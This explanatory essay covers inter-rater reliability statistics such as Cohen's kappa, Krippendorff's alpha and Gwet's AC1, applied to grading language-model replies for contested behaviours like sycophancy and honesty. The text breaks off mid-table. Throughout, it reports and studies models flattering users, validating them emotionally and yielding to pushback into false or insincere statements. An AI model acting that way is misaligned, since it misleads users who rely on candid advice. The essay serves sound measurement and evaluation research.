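# Inter-rater reliability when the graded behaviour has no standard definition

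## What it means to grade a behaviour that has no agreed definition

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which people who grade the same material independently give it the same grades. Social scientists use it to check how consistently several researchers sort the same interviews into categories. AI researchers now ask people to label language models' replies for behaviours such as sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear) or honesty, compute a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, and offer a high value as a reason to trust the labels. But researchers still dispute what sycophancy and honesty are in a language model, and the statistic does not reflect that dispute.

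In an invented case, a user has written a business plan for a candle shop and is about to sign the lease. The plan puts rent and wages at $9,000 a month and sales at $7,000. The model replies, "You've clearly put real care into this, and I can see why you're excited. Before you sign anything, it would be worth going over the monthly figures again, because costs look higher than sales." Two people grade the reply. One marks it sycophantic because the shop would lose money every month, and the reply raises this only after the pleasantries, as something to go over. The other marks it kind because it tells the user about the shortfall before the lease is signed and contains nothing false.

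Each of these two people is a *rater* (a coder in qualitative research, an annotator in language technology). The reply is an *item*, the unit that receives a grade. The raters' written instructions, such as "mark a reply sycophantic if it praises work that does not merit praise", form a *rubric*, which qualitative researchers call a codebook. Sycophancy, the property that the grades are supposed to capture, is the *construct*. An *operationalisation* is a specific procedure for turning the construct into labels, such as using this rubric with three raters and a majority vote. A language model that applies the rubric in place of people is an *LLM judge*.

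A *gold label* is the label that researchers treat as correct for an item. Nobody has one for the candle shop. Researchers can make one, as Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) did in *Social Sycophancy* when they checked an LLM judge against the majority vote of three annotators. This is sensible, but the vote records what three people thought. In *Position*, which treats AI evaluation as a social science measurement problem, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels to check a measurement against.

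### Reliability and validity

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, distinguish *reliability*, the degree to which a measure produces the same answer each time, from *validity*, the degree to which it produces the correct one. They add that the fit between an instrument and its construct is always approximate for human behaviour and beliefs, and that social science has relied heavily on reliability as a result. Researchers can calculate reliability, but not validity, from the labels alone.

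A rubric can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose it read "mark a reply sycophantic if it opens with a compliment". Almost any two raters would agree on almost every item. They would also put the candle-shop reply in the same class as "This is brilliant, sign today", and anyone who thinks sycophancy involves misleading the user would object that the rubric measures opening compliments. Heavy disagreement, however, limits how valid the labels can be, because if two raters give opposite labels to the same item and a correct label exists, one of them is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, likewise calls reliability necessary but insufficient for benchmarks, since a benchmark can keep reproducing a score while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover.

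McDonald and colleagues distinguish reliability, where coders independently apply the same code to a piece of text, from agreement that coders reach by discussing their differences. If the two candle-shop raters discuss the reply and both label it "kind", they have made a shared decision, but we still don't know whether a third person with the same rubric would have labelled it that way.

Wallach and colleagues offer a way to locate a disagreement. They separate the range of meanings a concept has, the explicit definition a researcher chooses from that range, the instruments that apply the definition (rubrics, raters, scoring rules), and the resulting measurements. People can then argue separately about whether the definition is right and whether the instruments apply it properly. The two raters of the candle-shop reply might both think that sycophancy means unearned praise, but differ over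 whether "real care" is unearned. Or one might think that sycophancy is a matter of tone, while the other thinks it depends on whether the user ends up misinformed. The agreement statistic would be equally low in both cases. A better rubric with worked examples could settle the disagreement over "real care", but it could end the one over tone and misinformation only by choosing one of the two definitions.

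### What stands behind the labels

What agreement is worth depends on what else could settle the matter, and here three situations need separating.

Sometimes anyone can look up the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think Nice is the capital of France." If the model goes along with this, a researcher can confirm in an atlas that it has endorsed a falsehood. Agreement between raters adds little, because the researcher can check each rater's grade against the atlas. Five raters who all thought Nice was the capital would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Low agreement would suggest that at least one rater was careless or badly informed.

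In other cases there is no answer key, but people share a definition. For example, competent readers deciding whether a reply takes a position on a factual question or dodges it mostly know what it means to assert something, and a convention can settle borderline phrases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts "some people say" as taking no clear position. If several readers who know what they are looking for work separately and agree, they are most likely right, although they might all have misread the same ambiguous sentence. If they disagree, more training or a clearer rubric will probably help.

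The candle shop example belongs to the remaining situation, in which people dispute the definition itself. High agreement would show that the raters read the rubric the same way. It might also show that they had similar backgrounds, or that the rubric was so mechanical that they had nothing to judge. It could not show that the rubric describes sycophancy. Tightening the instructions raises agreement without settling the dispute over the definition.

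A single project can contain both an agreed definition and a disputed one, which makes its agreement figure easy to misread. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. A researcher might define such text by a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and ask raters to count the patterns in each output. Careful readers can be expected to agree on whether a sentence equates a group with an animal, but they may still dispute whether the list adequately defines "demeaning text". Wallach and colleagues imagine a colleague who notices that the list omits common slurs, a gap that would remain even if the raters' counts agreed almost perfectly.

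Disputed definitions are common in this field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. They singled out benchmarks for alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), which often target notions like "harmlessness".

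### Two disputed constructs: sycophancy and honesty

By one definition, a model is sycophantic when it gives up a correct answer because the user pushes back. By another, which Cheng and colleagues proposed, it is sycophantic when it excessively protects the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

The candle-shop reply is not sycophantic in the sense of giving up a correct answer, because the model never gave one up. It may be sycophantic in the face-protecting sense. Cheng and colleagues argue that their definition includes the older one, because agreeing with someone's false claim is one way of sparing their face. That is plausible, but the broader definition requires someone to decide how much protection is excessive. Cheng and colleagues report that models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared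 with 22% for people who answered the same requests for advice. However, they do not treat the human answers as correct, and strangers giving advice online may themselves be too warm or too cold.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to the candle-shop case. They had a model write two replies to each of 50 requests for advice. Both replies opened with the same warm sentence and went through the same reasoning, but the candid one reached the conclusion that the facts supported, while the flattering one sided with the user. The emotional-validation scorer from ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, flagged all 50 candid replies and 48 of the flattering ones. Pulipaka and colleagues' own LLM judge flagged none of the candid replies and 48 of the flattering ones.

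Both groups had measured agreement using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Cheng and colleagues' annotators reached at least 0.63 with one another on every metric, and their LLM judge reached at least 0.65 with the annotators' majority vote. The judge in *FIGS* reached 0.75 with human labels for sycophancy on one set of conversations and 0.63 on a held-out test set. The humans reached 0.60 with one another on the first set. Despite these respectable figures, the two instruments gave opposite labels to all 50 candid replies.

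This result does not discredit ELEPHANT. The makers of a competing benchmark designed the test and wrote the replies for it, and they say they do not accuse ELEPHANT's scorers of misdetecting what they target. ELEPHANT also has a scorer for whether a reply accepts the user's framing, which flagged 10% of the candid replies and 88% of the flattering ones. The agreement figures for emotional validation support the claim that people and an LLM judge can recognise it. Whether emotional validation is sycophancy is a separate question, and even perfect agreement among Cheng and colleagues' annotators could not have revealed the conflict with *FIGS*.

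An honest model can be defined as one that says what is true or as one that says what it believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) separates the two, calling a system truthful if it states only what is true and honest if it states only what it believes. Under these definitions, a model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it in good faith is honest but untruthful. If a user pushes it into stating a different date that happens to be right, it is truthful but dishonest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to prefer the belief-based standard: a system can always be honest, but truthfulness may be too much to ask if it does not know everything about its environment.

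In *Position*, an essay on the principle that AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write that consensus on the meaning of honesty "remains elusive". They find early work that equates honesty with accurate information, later work that defines it as a model admitting what it does not know, and other work that defines it as staying objective without pandering to the user. This last definition makes sycophancy a kind of dishonesty, so the two constructs overlap.

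The belief-based definition also creates a practical problem for raters, who see only the reply. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what the model assesses to be true, and that where they cannot, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". Raters with a search engine may agree closely on whether a statement is true, but if they record that judgement as "honest", the label may still be wrong.

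### What depends on the grades

People use these grades to rank models. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, a review of 70 papers with a survey of experts, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model changes its answers when they are rebutted, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They think the two benchmarks measure different things under one name; if both measured the same thing, at least one would be wrong. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, had already counted five ways of operationalising sycophancy, and found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

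Researchers also use human grades to validate LLM judges, which then grade alone. In *FIGS*, one judge scored 8,000 transcripts, 500 for each of eight models under each of two sets of instructions. The judge applied to all of them whatever definition the human raters had taken from the rubric.

Companies also use these grades to support public claims that a behaviour has become rarer. Ye and colleagues recount that OpenAI reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, yet the model still showed a good deal of it on ELEPHANT. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that new training data had cut sycophancy in relationship advice by roughly half in two of its models. Such claims may be accurate for the behaviour the company graded, but the experiments in *FIGS* show how much the choice of definition can matter. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8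 Flash to put accuracy first, its failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failure rate for acknowledging users' feelings and choices properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Under a definition that counts warmth as sycophancy, some of that coldness would look like further progress. A California bill, SB 1119, differs from both definitions above by defining "excessively sycophantic" behaviour by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and decisions.

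Suppose a developer reports that its new model is half as sycophantic as the old one, and that its raters agreed with a kappa of 0.8. A reader can infer that the raters applied their rubric in much the same way. What else can the reader conclude from the kappa?

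## How kappa and related statistics measure agreement

A kappa of 0.8 means that two raters achieved 80% of the possible agreement beyond what chance would have given. How meaningful that figure is depends on how chance agreement is defined, and statisticians have proposed several conflicting models. The choice of model hardly matters when about half of the graded replies show the behaviour. When few of them do, one well-known statistic can be 0.28 and another 0.88 on the same labels.

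Suppose two raters, Rosa and Tom, each mark the same 200 replies "yes" or "no" for sycophancy. They agree on "yes" for 90 replies and "no" for 90, and disagree about the other 20. Their raw agreement, the share of items to which they gave the same label, is 180 out of 200, or 90%.

That sounds high, but the two would have agreed on some items even if neither had read a word. Two people who choose between two labels by tossing coins agree half the time, and with three equally likely labels they would agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when both people use one label much more than the others. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these statistics, discusses a case in which 95% of items belong under one label. Two people who used the labels at those rates without looking at the items would agree on 90.5% of them, so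 a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed this correction:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

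To find Pe, Cohen keeps each rater's *base rate*, the share of items to which that rater gives a particular label. He then works out how often the labels would match if the raters were statistically independent, meaning that Rosa's label for a reply would be no help in predicting Tom's. Rosa marked 100 of the 200 replies yes, and so did Tom. Independent raters with these base rates would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the replies and both say no to another 25%. Pe is therefore 0.5, and

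kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The two raters' base rates can differ. In an example from Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, one rater puts 55 of 100 subjects into a category and the other puts 40 there. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.40 for that category plus 0.45 × 0.60 for the other, or 0.49. The raters agree on 75 subjects, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51. With more than two categories, chance agreement is still the sum of the products of the raters' base rates for each category.

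Kappa suits two raters who have both labelled every item with unordered labels. It is negative if they agree less often than independent raters would.

Cohen described kappa as the proportion of agreement left after chance agreement is removed, which makes Pe sound like the share of items on which raters agreed by guessing. Gwet objects that the formula for Pe gives a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent, and the ratings of two people who apply a rubric competently are not. He is right that Pe isn't the share of items on which Rosa and Tom guessed. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, treat independence as a benchmark instead. They interpret Pe as the agreement that the two raters' base rates would produce by themselves, and kappa compares the raters' actual agreement with this benchmark, which makes sense whether or not anyone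 guessed.

### More raters, ordered labels and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, extends the idea to three or more raters. It suits unordered labels where every item has the same number of ratings. Since three people can partly agree, Fleiss counts pairs. If two raters say yes to a reply and the third says no, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the reply scores 1/3. In general, with m raters, of whom n₁ choose the first label, n₂ the second and so on,

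agreement on one item = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [m(m − 1)]

Po is the average of these scores. For Pe, Fleiss pools the labels from all the raters. If 30% of the pooled labels are yes, Pe is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The rest of the calculation is the same as Cohen's.

The pooling changes the model of chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses a separate base rate for each rater, while Fleiss' kappa uses one rate for all raters, as William Scott's two-rater coefficient, pi, did in 1955. Fleiss' kappa therefore generalises Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio trace a good deal of confusion in later papers to its misleading name.

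When the labels have an order, such as "not sycophantic", "mildly sycophantic" and "severely sycophantic", it seems wrong to treat a disagreement between neighbouring labels as seriously as one between the two ends. Cohen's weighted kappa (1968) gives each pair of labels a weight, which is 0 for a match and grows with the distance between them:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (expected weighted disagreement)

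Weighted kappa calculates expected disagreement as if the two raters scored independently, each with their own base rates. On a five-point scale with linear weights, a one-point difference counts a quarter as much as the largest possible difference. With quadratic weights, it counts a sixteenth as much. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements, information requests and checks. They agree on 88. Six of the disagreements are between statements and requests, with a weight of 1, and six are between requests and checks, with a weight of one half. Observed disagreement is (6 + 3) / 100 = 0.09, expected disagreement is 0.49, and weighted kappa is 0.82, against 0.80 without weights. For scores on a continuous scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between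 the items.

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha covers nearly all of these cases with a single formula:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement within items and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives versions of alpha for any number of raters, for unordered, ordered and numerical labels, and for missing data. If an item has only one label, that label is left out of the calculation because there is nothing to pair it with.

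Alpha's model of chance is easiest to picture as a pile of slips. Put every label from every rater on its own slip, mix the slips, and draw two. With unordered labels, De is the probability that the two slips differ. For two raters and two labels, with no gaps, this works out as

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of items on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ count the two kinds of label. In one of Krippendorff's examples two observers judge ten items and disagree on four. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095. They agreed on 60% of the items, and almost none of that was beyond chance.

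For other kinds of label, a distance function replaces the simple match or mismatch, and the choice of function affects the result. Krippendorff computes alpha for one set of labels from four observers on 12 items and gets 0.743 when the numbers are treated as names, 0.815 as ranks, 0.849 as points on an interval scale and 0.797 as points on a ratio scale. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported alpha without knowing its distance function.

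With two raters and unordered labels, Krippendorff's alpha is Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. Both statistics calculate chance agreement as the probability that two labels drawn at random from the raters' pooled labels match. The correction arises because the draws are made without replacement for alpha but with replacement for pi. For N items, alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi)/(2N), which quickly becomes negligible as N grows.

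Krippendorff's formula for alpha gives different values from Cohen's kappa even for two annotators with unordered labels and no missing values, a case in which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures in language technology, states that the two are mathematically equivalent. On Krippendorff's ten-item example, kappa is 0.091 and alpha is 0.095. These values are close only by coincidence, because alpha is Scott's pi (0.048 here) plus a small-sample correction, and with so few items that correction is slightly larger than the gap between pi and kappa. The difference is clearer in a larger, invented case, where two raters label 100 replies, agree on 20 yeses and 40 noes, and disagree on 40. If the disagreements split evenly, so that each rater says yes to 20 replies that the other rejects, kappa and alpha are both 0.17. If one rater instead says yes to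 all 40 disputed replies and the other says no, kappa rises to 0.29 while alpha stays at 0.17.

For the same observed agreement, kappa is higher when raters have different base rates, because they are expected to agree less often by chance. Whether this is desirable depends on what the figure is for. Artstein and Poesio compare the raters to two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says buy and a pessimist who usually says sell. When these two agree on a stock, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists, and kappa reflects that. But if the aim is to test whether other people could follow the same instructions and get the same labels, a systematic difference between raters is a failure like any other, and pi or alpha is the better choice. Most AI studies have this second aim, since they check a sample of labels to decide whether to trust a much larger set.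 The gap between the statistics is usually small in practice. In an annotation study with 18 subjects, Artstein and Poesio found no difference larger than the third decimal place.

### When the behaviour is rare

Rosa and Tom then grade another 200 replies, from a model that is seldom sycophantic. Both say yes to 5 and both say no to 175. Each also says yes to 10 replies that the other marks no, so they again agree on 180 of the 200.

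| | Balanced set | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 5 |
| Both say no | 90 | 175 |
| Only Rosa says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only Tom says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Each rater now says yes to 15 of the 200 replies, a base rate of 0.075. Observed agreement is 0.900 and chance agreement is 0.075² + 0.925² = 0.861, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861), or about 0.28. Alpha pools the two raters' 400 labels, of which 30 are yes and 370 are no. The raters disagree on 20 replies, so alpha is 1 − (399 × 20) / (30 × 370), which is also about 0.28.

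Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to results like this in two 1990 papers, and such results became known as the "kappa paradox". According to Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, they complained that kappa is unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly. They described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when raters' base rates diverge.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin responded in 1993 with two adjusted versions of kappa. One adjusts for differences between the raters' base rates, and the other adjusts for both those differences and rarity. In an earlier edition of his chapter, Gwet points out that both already existed. The first is Scott's pi. The second is the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of labels. With two labels this coefficient is 2Po − 1, or 0.80 for both of the sets above. It is raw agreement on a different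 scale, so it cannot distinguish the two sets any better than raw agreement can. It also depends on the number of labels in the rubric, and would rise to 0.875 if the rubric had three more labels that neither rater ever used. Gwet dismisses this objection, arguing that adding labels to inflate a score is malpractice and not a flaw in the statistic. But a rubric can have unused labels even when nobody meant to inflate the score.

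Gwet's own solution is AC1, for which he made the case in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). It suits unordered labels from two or more raters, and a weighted version, AC2, handles ordered ones. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average of the raters' base rates for yes. With K labels, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* sets out, one adds up p(1 − p) for every label and divides by K − 1. Chance agreement can then never exceed 0.5. For the rare behaviour it is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.139, and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139), or about 0.88.

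The formula assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a coin for the rest. They can agree by chance only on items where at least one of them is guessing, and on those they match half the time, so Pe is half the share of items that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels divide, as 4p(1 − p), on the theory that an even split may be a sign of guessing. But an even split can also mean that half the replies are sycophantic. The estimate is 28% for the rare behaviour, which is believable, and 100% for the balanced set, which cannot be right. If at least one rater had been guessing on every reply, Rosa and Tom would have agreed on about half of them instead of 90%.

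Vach and Gerke make a more damaging criticism. If both raters have base rate p, AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that independent raters *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For the same observed agreement, it rises as p moves away from 50%, even though raters are then more likely to agree by chance. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each mark 90% of items positive and never agree on a negative one. They agree on 80% of the items, the minimum possible with those base rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

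Supporters of AC1 think a coefficient should be high when raw agreement is high. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compared kappa and AC1 on diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas ran from 0.57 to 1.00 and their AC1 values from 0.76 to 1.00. Wongpakaran and colleagues count AC1's closeness to the percentage of agreement in its favour. But chance correction exists because that percentage can mislead, so closeness to it is weak evidence that the correction works.

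Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. They argue that reliability requires the ability to tell categories apart. When one category is very common, raters can agree on most items without that ability, so the test is whether they agree on items in the rare category. They show that kappa for a rare label is close to the share of one rater's yes labels that the other rater shares. Rosa flagged 15 replies as sycophantic and Tom flagged 5 of those, or a third. The exact kappa is slightly lower, at 0.28.

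Equally skilled raters could produce both tables. Suppose every reply has a correct label, and Rosa and Tom each have a 94.7% chance of choosing it, whether or not the reply is sycophantic. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently (raters who share mistakes agree more often). The expected result is the balanced table if 100 of the 200 replies are sycophantic, and the rare-behaviour table, to within a fraction of a reply, if only 5 are. The critics of kappa are therefore right that a fall from 0.80 to 0.28 need not mean anyone has become worse at the job.

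The labels in the rare set are much worse, though. In the balanced set, about 95 of the 100 replies that Rosa marks yes are sycophantic. In the rare set, fewer than 5 of her 15 are, because a small error rate across 195 non-sycophantic replies produces about ten false positives. A rater who answered no to everything would get 97.5% of those labels right, more than either rater did. Anyone who used the yes labels to collect sycophantic replies, count them, or compare two models by their number would be working mostly with mislabelled replies. For these purposes, 0.28 describes the labels accurately, while 0.88 dangerously overstates their quality.

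Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, found the same pattern with LLM judges. Three models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended laboratory tests or a specialist, which few answers did. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of the answers and OLMo and Qwen on 96.24%, but their kappas were 0.000 and 0.375 respectively. Kappa distinguishes the pairs because OLMo and Qwen picked out some of the same answers, while Llama and Qwen agreed no more often than independent judges would. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater never uses the rare label. For example, a judge that always said no and one that said yes to 3.78% of answers would agree on 96.22% of them, with a kappa of zero and an AC1 of 0.96.

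Researchers often validate a judge on a set with plenty of sycophantic replies, since a random sample might contain hardly any. Because kappa depends on how rare the behaviour is, a kappa of 0.80 on such a set does not carry over to ordinary conversations. If one reply in 40 were sycophantic and the judge's error rate stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.28. Publishing the four counts in the table would let readers work out how kappa changes.

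### Cut-offs

Researchers usually interpret a kappa by looking it up in a list of bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

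Krippendorff, who works in content analysis, set stricter limits, asking for at least 0.800 and allowing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. Artstein and Poesio note that he first proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers, by contrast, often accept anything above 0.4. The lowest value in the range for Cheng and colleagues' annotators, 0.63, is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but below Krippendorff's minimum for a tentative conclusion.

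A universal cut-off for acceptable agreement is unlikely, because the agreement needed depends on how the labels will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* makes this point about clinical measurements, and it applies equally to grading replies. Noisy labels may be good enough to show that one model is sycophantic five times as often as another, but useless for detecting a 10% improvement.

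A cut-off for one coefficient is also of little use for another. By Landis and Koch's bands, Rosa and Tom's agreement on the rare behaviour is "fair" if they report kappa and "almost perfect" if they report AC1. Vach and Gerke say nobody should apply the bands to AC1. They add that urging researchers to switch coefficients while keeping the bands amounts to whitewashing poor rating instruments.

### How many items it takes

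Suppose Rosa and Tom had labelled only 50 replies, about half of them sycophantic, and agreed on 45. Kappa would again be about 0.80, but another 50 replies might have given a rather different figure. A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. The simplest version takes the standard error of the raw agreement and divides it by 1 − Pe:

standard error = √(Po(1 − Po) / N) / (1 − Pe) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) / 0.5 ≈ 0.085

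A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.63 to 0.97. The true kappa could therefore plausibly be close to perfect or below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. With 200 replies the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.88, which still includes values on both sides of 0.80. Estimating kappa to within 0.05 would require about 550 replies.

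*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared human and machine coders on 14 yes-or-no classification tasks, with 100 texts for each task. With a sample of that size, kappa for two raters who agree 90% of the time on a balanced task has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

Rare behaviours need far more items, because kappa then depends on only a few of them. Suppose Rosa and Tom agree on 45 of 50 replies from the seldom-sycophantic model, and their five disagreements split three to two. Kappa is −0.05 if no reply got a yes from both of them, 0.23 if one did, and 0.39 if two did. More than a quarter of random samples of 50 would contain no such reply. Even with all 200 replies, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.05 to 0.51 under a fuller version of the formula, which also allows for error in the base rates.

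Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule for sample size, which is that each label should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. At a base rate of 0.075, two independent raters would both say yes to only 0.56% of replies, so the rule requires about 890 replies. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends finding the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, and recalculating alpha for each.

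All these intervals account only for chance variation in which replies were sampled. They treat the raters as fixed, so rating more replies would not show whether two other people would have agreed as well as Rosa and Tom did.

### What goes into the formulas

Po is the proportion of labels that match. Pe is calculated from each rater's base rates in Cohen's kappa, from the pooled labels in Fleiss' kappa, alpha and AC1, and from the number of available labels in the Brennan–Prediger coefficient. The standard error also depends on the number of items. Someone who has never seen the replies or the rubric could calculate all of these from two columns of labels, and none of them uses a correct answer.

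One can check this by swapping yes and no throughout both raters' columns, which leaves every coefficient in the table above unchanged. If Rosa and Tom had been right about 94.7% of the replies before the swap, they would be wrong about 94.7% of them after it, and kappa would still be 0.80.

The calculation also doesn't use the definition of the behaviour. If Rosa and Tom had produced the same 400 labels with the rubric that counts opening compliments, kappa would still be 0.80. Weighted kappa and alpha do require one judgement about meaning, because the researcher has to decide how far apart the labels are. But the researcher can place "mildly sycophantic" closer to "not sycophantic" than "severely sycophantic" is without defining what a reply has to do to count as mildly sycophantic.

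## How qualitative researchers use agreement, and why some reject it

Qualitative researchers study material such as interviews, field notes and online posts. Before producing the two sets of labels used to calculate kappa, they often write their own categories, try them out on some of the material and then rewrite them. They call the categories *codes* and applying them *coding*. Some treat an agreement figure as basic evidence that the coding is sound, while others think that anyone who asks for one has misunderstood what coding is.

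### The codebook cycle

Suppose two researchers, Mina and Joel, want to know how small-business owners feel about the advice they get from chatbots. They interview 60 owners and divide the transcripts into 1,000 passages. After reading some of the passages together, they draft a codebook with a name, a definition and a few examples for each code. "Encouraged" covers passages in which an owner took the chatbot's praise as real support, "flattered" covers those in which the owner took it as an attempt to win them over, and "other" covers everything else.

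Mina and Joel then independently code the same fresh sample of passages and compute kappa. If it is too low, they go through the passages on which they differed, work out why, and revise the definitions. They test the revised codebook on another fresh sample and repeat the process until kappa is high enough. Then they split the remaining passages between them, so that only one person codes each passage. They justify this with the last kappa, which estimates how much it matters whether a passage went to Mina or to Joel.

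In *How We Code*, Shaffer and Ruis explain why each test needs fresh material. If Mina and Joel retested themselves on passages they had just argued about, they would remember what they had decided, and a high kappa would partly measure their memories. Shaffer and Ruis set aside a stock of passages that no coder has seen in any form, even as a list of common words, and draw every test from it. They also want a separate kappa for each code, since a good result for one cannot make up for a bad result for another. Their standard is unusually strict. In their example, two people code 80 items for references to friendship and reach a kappa of 0.91, but Shaffer and Ruis do not accept the code because 80 items are too few to rule out a true value below 0.90.

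McDonald and colleagues used a short version of the cycle in their own study to decide which of 650 conference papers counted as qualitative research. Two of them coded 30 papers and agreed on every one. They then coded another 70 and disagreed on seven, which gave a kappa of 0.849. After settling the seven by discussion, they divided the remaining papers between them. Their labels were "include", "partial" (for papers where qualitative methods were secondary) and "exclude". Most of the disagreements were between "partial" and "exclude", and these did not affect which papers the study included, because it left out papers with either label.

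### Independent labels and agreed labels

Kappa has to be calculated from the labels that Mina and Joel chose before they talked, because its comparison with chance means nothing once one coder's label depends on the other's. Suppose they disagreed on 20 of 100 passages and then settled all 20 by discussion. Kappa calculated from the settled labels would be 1 however bad the codebook was, and whether Joel gave way because Mina pointed out a sentence he had missed or because she was his supervisor.

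Coding by discussion is still a respectable method. Shaffer and Ruis call it "social moderation" and accept it as a way to code a whole data set. The agreed labels may well be better than either coder's own, since two people can catch each other's mistakes. But the agreed labels have no reliability figure, and a kappa from the earlier, independent round can't supply one because it measures how well the coders agreed when working alone.

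Discussion can also make the labels worse. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, discusses junior members deferring to senior ones, teams sliding into conformity, and coders giving way on one passage in return for another. All of these produce complete agreement, and a reader who sees only the final labels cannot tell whether the coders really agreed.

Labels that coders supposedly chose alone may not be independent. In 1966 the sociologist Julius Roth described coders on a research project who found their coding system inadequate and hated the reliability checks. They conspired to produce a coefficient of 0.70 on checking days so that the work could go on.

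### How revision can raise kappa without improving the codes

When Mina and Joel revise a definition, they may make it clearer, or they may make it easier to apply by dropping a distinction they found hard. Kappa will rise in either case.

Suppose that in their first test of 100 passages the two coders agree on 20 as "encouraged", 10 as "flattered" and 50 as "other". On 16 passages one chooses "encouraged" and the other chooses "flattered", and on the remaining 4 they split between "encouraged" and "other". The disagreements divide evenly, so both coders use each code equally often. They decide that "encouraged" and "flattered" are too hard to tell apart and merge them into "liked the tone". The table shows the effect on the same 100 passages.

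| | Three codes | Two codes after the merger |
|---|---|---|
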